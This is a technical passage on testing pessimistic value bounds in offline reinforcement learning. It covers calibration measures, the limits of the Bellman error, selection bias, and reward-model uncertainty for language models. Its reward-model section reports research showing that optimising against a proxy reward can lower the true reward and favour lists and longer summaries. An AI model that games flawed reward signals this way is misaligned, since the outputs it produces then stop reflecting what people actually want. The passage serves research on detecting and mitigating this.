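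### Measures that do not test a bound

Running policies takes a lot of resources, and papers often report something easier to compute. One common test checks whether an uncertainty score is higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones. The result depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every penalty by 1,000 would not change it, even though the lower bounds would then be almost the same as the plain estimates.

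Correlation with the error has the same limitation. If three estimates are too high by 10, 20 and 40, and their penalties are 1, 2 and 4, the correlation is perfect but all three bounds are wrong. With a constant penalty of 50, all three bounds hold, even though the penalty is uncorrelated with the error.

Calibration tests do examine the scale, but they average over groups. Van der Laan's criterion requires that, among states with similar predicted values, predictions match their Bellman backups on average. Suppose every state in a group has a predicted value of 50, and the episode ends after one more reward. If that reward averages 70 in half of the states and 30 in the others, the group passes, but a lower bound of 45 is too high for half of its states. Hoarau's criterion for epistemic uncertainty is stricter because it groups inputs by the whole distribution of predictions, not just by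 their mean. But if the model gives all these states the same distribution, they still form one group.

The most tempting substitute is the Bellman error, because one can estimate it from the dataset without knowing any true values. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that it is a poor guide to the error in value. If Δ is the value error, then

Bellman error at (s,a) = Δ(s,a) − γ E[Δ(s′,a′)]

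Value errors of the same sign at successive states largely cancel in the Bellman error, so the Bellman error can be much smaller than the value error. With a discount factor γ = 0.99 and an average absolute Bellman error of 1 over the states a policy visits, the average absolute value error can be anything from about 0.5 to 100.

When data is missing, even a Bellman error of zero guarantees nothing about the accuracy of the value estimates. In one example, all rewards are zero, so the true value of every state is 0, and the dataset contains a single transition, from state 0 to state 1. A network that assigns 99 to state 0 and 100 to state 1 still satisfies the Bellman equation exactly on this transition, because 99 = 0 + 0.99 × 100.

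Fujimoto and colleagues also compared two ways of training value networks on simulated robots. One minimises the Bellman error directly, and the other, fitted Q-evaluation, repeatedly trains the network towards temporarily fixed targets. Some datasets came from the policy being evaluated and others from a noisy version of it. At the noise level of 0.5 shown here, half of the actions were completely random. The Bellman errors are mean squares, and the value errors are fractions of the average true value.

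| Robot and data | Direct: Bellman error | Direct: value error | Fitted: Bellman error | Fitted: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, same policy | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| Cheetah, noisy policy | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, same policy | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noisy policy | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisy humanoid data, the direct method's Bellman error was about 7,000 times smaller, but its value error was six times larger. The Bellman error is still informative among networks trained by the same algorithm on the policy's own data, where the two errors were strongly correlated. But an auditor cannot use it to compare arbitrary value functions, and valid bounds based on it, such as Xie and colleagues' bound, need further assumptions.

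### Why optimisation breaks average coverage

Choosing the policy with the highest bound favours bounds that are wrong, as the example with 1,000 policies showed. This happens even with a short list of candidates. If 20 independent bounds each hold with probability 95%, all of them hold with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If the policies are equally good, the highest bound is false whenever any of the bounds is false, which happens 64% of the time.

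The union bound corrects for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error among the policies, as in the bandit. With normal errors, this raises the amount subtracted from 1.64 to 2.81 standard deviations. Offsetting the increase would take 2.9 times as much data, or about ten times as much for a million policies, so the data needed grows slowly with the number of policies. The union bound holds even if the errors are dependent, but the 5% must be divided among all the policies that the search could have returned, including those nobody looked at.

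*Inference on the Best Policies with Many Covariates* (2022) shows the problem in a simulation in which no policy has any effect. Confidence intervals for the policies that ranked highest contained the true effect less often than they should, and coverage fell further with more covariates.

A correction for selection must target a specific quantity. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes between the error in estimating the chosen option's value, the error in estimating the best option's value, and the regret from choosing wrongly. Someone about to deploy a policy needs a bound on the value of the policy they chose.

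The union bound corrects for chance errors but not for bias. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines the practice of evaluating a policy with a model that predicts the outcomes of untried decisions. Of 55 recent papers in *Management Science* that reported improvements from data-driven policies, 53 used this method. A common safeguard is to choose the policy with a model trained on one half of the data and evaluate it with a model trained on the other half. This removes the effect of chance errors, but both models may have the same bias.

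For example, suppose a drug works for 10% of patients in a rare group and 60% of all other patients, and the rare group makes up 1% of the patients who took it. A model that ignores the group predicts a 59.5% success rate for everybody. It is accurate and well calibrated on the records, and a second model trained on the other half of the data is nearly the same. If the usual treatment works for 50% of the rare group, the optimised policy moves the whole group to the drug. The second model then predicts a gain of 9.5 percentage points for the group, when the drug actually lowers its success rate by 40 points.

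Bastani and colleagues tested this on a simulation of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could do better than a random one. Model-based evaluation still estimated stable gains of around 60%, while published studies of the problem had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The published gains could still be real, and the designers of one of the algorithms have since produced estimates that do not depend on a model. But the experiment shows why an audit should use states that the policy visits after optimisation. Records of the old policy would have contained few of the cases in which the model was wrong.

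### Reward models as the one-step case

Language models provide a simpler setting for testing uncertainty estimates. The prompt is the state, a complete response is the action, and a reward model predicts the reward. The reward model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. There is no next state, so an error cannot spread through later backups. The simplest way to optimise the predicted reward is best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and returns the one with the highest predicted reward.

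Suppose n responses are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1. The response with the highest score is then the one with the largest error. On average, that error grows roughly as √(2 ln n), a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of pessimistic selection. The average is about 1.8 for 16 responses and 3.9 for 12,500. Subtracting 1.64 standard deviations from each score gives a lower bound that holds for 95% of responses, but with n = 12,500, the bound for the chosen response exceeds its true value by about 2.3 on average.

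How much this matters depends on the goal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n is optimal, up to constant factors, for the share of comparisons its chosen response wins, but not for expected reward, which is what a bound on value concerns.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) treats the scores of a "gold" reward model with seven billion parameters as the true reward, so the true reward is known. The gold model labels pairs of responses, and smaller reward models, most often with 44 million parameters, learn from those labels. In one version of the experiment, 25% of the labels are wrong, to imitate disagreement among people.

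More optimisation against a single small reward model eventually lowers the gold score while the predicted reward keeps rising. Coste and colleagues compared single reward models with ensembles of five. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the gold score did not fall when they used the lowest of the five predictions, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. It fell when they used the plain mean and the labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones. When they trained the language model with reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules also needed a small penalty for departing from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

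Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with human labels. They first had to deal with an arbitrary offset in the rewards. Preference data determine only differences in reward, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves a model's fit unchanged. Two models that differ only in this way predict the same preferences, yet the standard deviation of their rewards is 2.5. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a training term that pulls the rewards of each pair towards a sum of zero. Without such a convention, neither the lowest prediction nor a lower bound has a definite meaning.

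They trained 25 reward models of each size, from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs chose different responses out of 16 more than half the time. On a summarisation task, the best-of-n summaries beat those of the original model in these shares of comparisons:

| Reward model used to choose | Share won |
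|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90% |

Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. Training a language model on their average reward increased the share of answers formatted as lists from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, and doubled the length of summaries. The reward models gave higher scores for the same features, so their disagreement did little to reveal these errors.

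The results also depended on the judge. The one used for the table was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. A separate language model that had not seen those data rated the responses as worse after further training in more cases. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, the gold model produces the labels, so it can't learn the same mistakes from them as the smaller models. It also can't reproduce the oddities of human preference data, which may partly explain the better results.

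Both studies measured the quality of the chosen responses. *RewardUQ* (2026) instead compares the uncertainty estimates themselves, for four methods:

| Method | Source of the spread |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on top of one fixed language model |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of small trainable changes to the language model's weights |
| Dropout | 20 random dropout patterns before the last layer |
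| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation for the final weights |

Each method gives an interval of the predicted reward plus or minus a multiple of the spread. A preference counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. One measure rewards confident correct preferences and penalises confident wrong ones. If w is the share of correct preferences, it is

score = (confident and correct) / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − (confident and wrong) / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

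where both numerators are shares of all pairs. With 80% correct, 40% confident and correct, and 4% confident and wrong, the score is 0.48 − 0.11 = 0.37. Two further measures test calibration. One compares predicted preference probabilities with observed frequencies. The other compares the ends of the intervals with these frequencies and counts only violations.

The models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters and were tested on RewardBench, a standard collection of response pairs. The Bayesian head did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads on one of the three training datasets. Starting from a language model already tuned to predict rewards often mattered more than the choice of method. Calibration errors were typically below 0.10 for the probabilities and below 0.04 for the bounds, although the error for the bounds rose sharply for the ensemble of heads at 32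 billion parameters.

More than 4% of the bounds can be wrong when the error is 0.04, because the calculation averages over groups of pairs with similar bounds. If a group has a lower bound of 0.65 on the preference probability, and the true probability is 0.9 for half of the pairs and 0.5 for the others, the observed frequency is 0.7. This is above the bound, so the measured error is zero even though half of the bounds are wrong. For this reason, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls for coverage at each individual prompt and response, but says that practical procedures only approximate it.

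*RewardUQ* also leaves out optimisation, to separate the quality of the estimates from the complications of training. Its response pairs come from a fixed benchmark, so it cannot detect errors that optimisation greatly amplifies, such as the preference for lists.

### Outside the data

An audit within the data support cannot test a bound outside that support, because two environments that differ only outside it produce the same records, as in Young's coin-flip example. A simulator fitted to the dataset does not help, because if the records stop at 100 mg, its returns for a dose of 110 mg are extrapolations.

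Young offers a partial test of whether more of the same data could help. If the data contain no information about the missing fact, adding more never reduces the epistemic uncertainty about the prediction, and can increase it. A statistically significant decrease therefore shows that the existing source of data is informative. The test gave the expected result in all 20 control runs. If the uncertainty doesn't decrease, the test is inconclusive, because a decrease may just require more data than anyone has added so far.

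### When a bound fails

The right fix for a failed audit depends on where the bound fails. If it fails by similar amounts near the data and far from it, the penalty is probably too small everywhere, and conformal recalibration on held-out cases may be enough. If it fails only far from the data, multiplying all the penalties by a constant would make the bound needlessly loose near the data and might still leave it wrong far from it.

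In the second case, the best remedy is to collect different data. A hospital that wants to know about a 110 mg dose needs a small trial in which patients receive that dose. In a simulator, researchers can use an exploration method such as DEVOTE to help choose which states to visit.

If collecting new data is too dangerous or expensive, one can restrict the policy to actions that appear reasonably often in the dataset. The restricted policy is a new policy and needs its own audit, but it may be much easier to evaluate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* points out that evaluating a policy requires data only along that policy's own path, while finding the best policy requires data along the best policy's path. The paper recommends value intervals as a condition for deployment, and describes a narrow interval centred above the old policy's value as a sign that deployment is safe. A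 stricter rule would require the lower end of the interval to be above that value, because an interval centred above it can still extend below it.

The last resort is the trivial bound, which assumes the worst possible outcome, but it can be applied to only part of a policy. Suppose a policy gives 3% of patients a dose of 110 mg and gives the other 97% doses that appear in the records. If the average benefit for the 97% is at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, counting the benefit for the 3% as 0 gives a lower bound of 0.97 × 0.8, or 0.776, for the whole policy, without any assumption about what 110 mg does.
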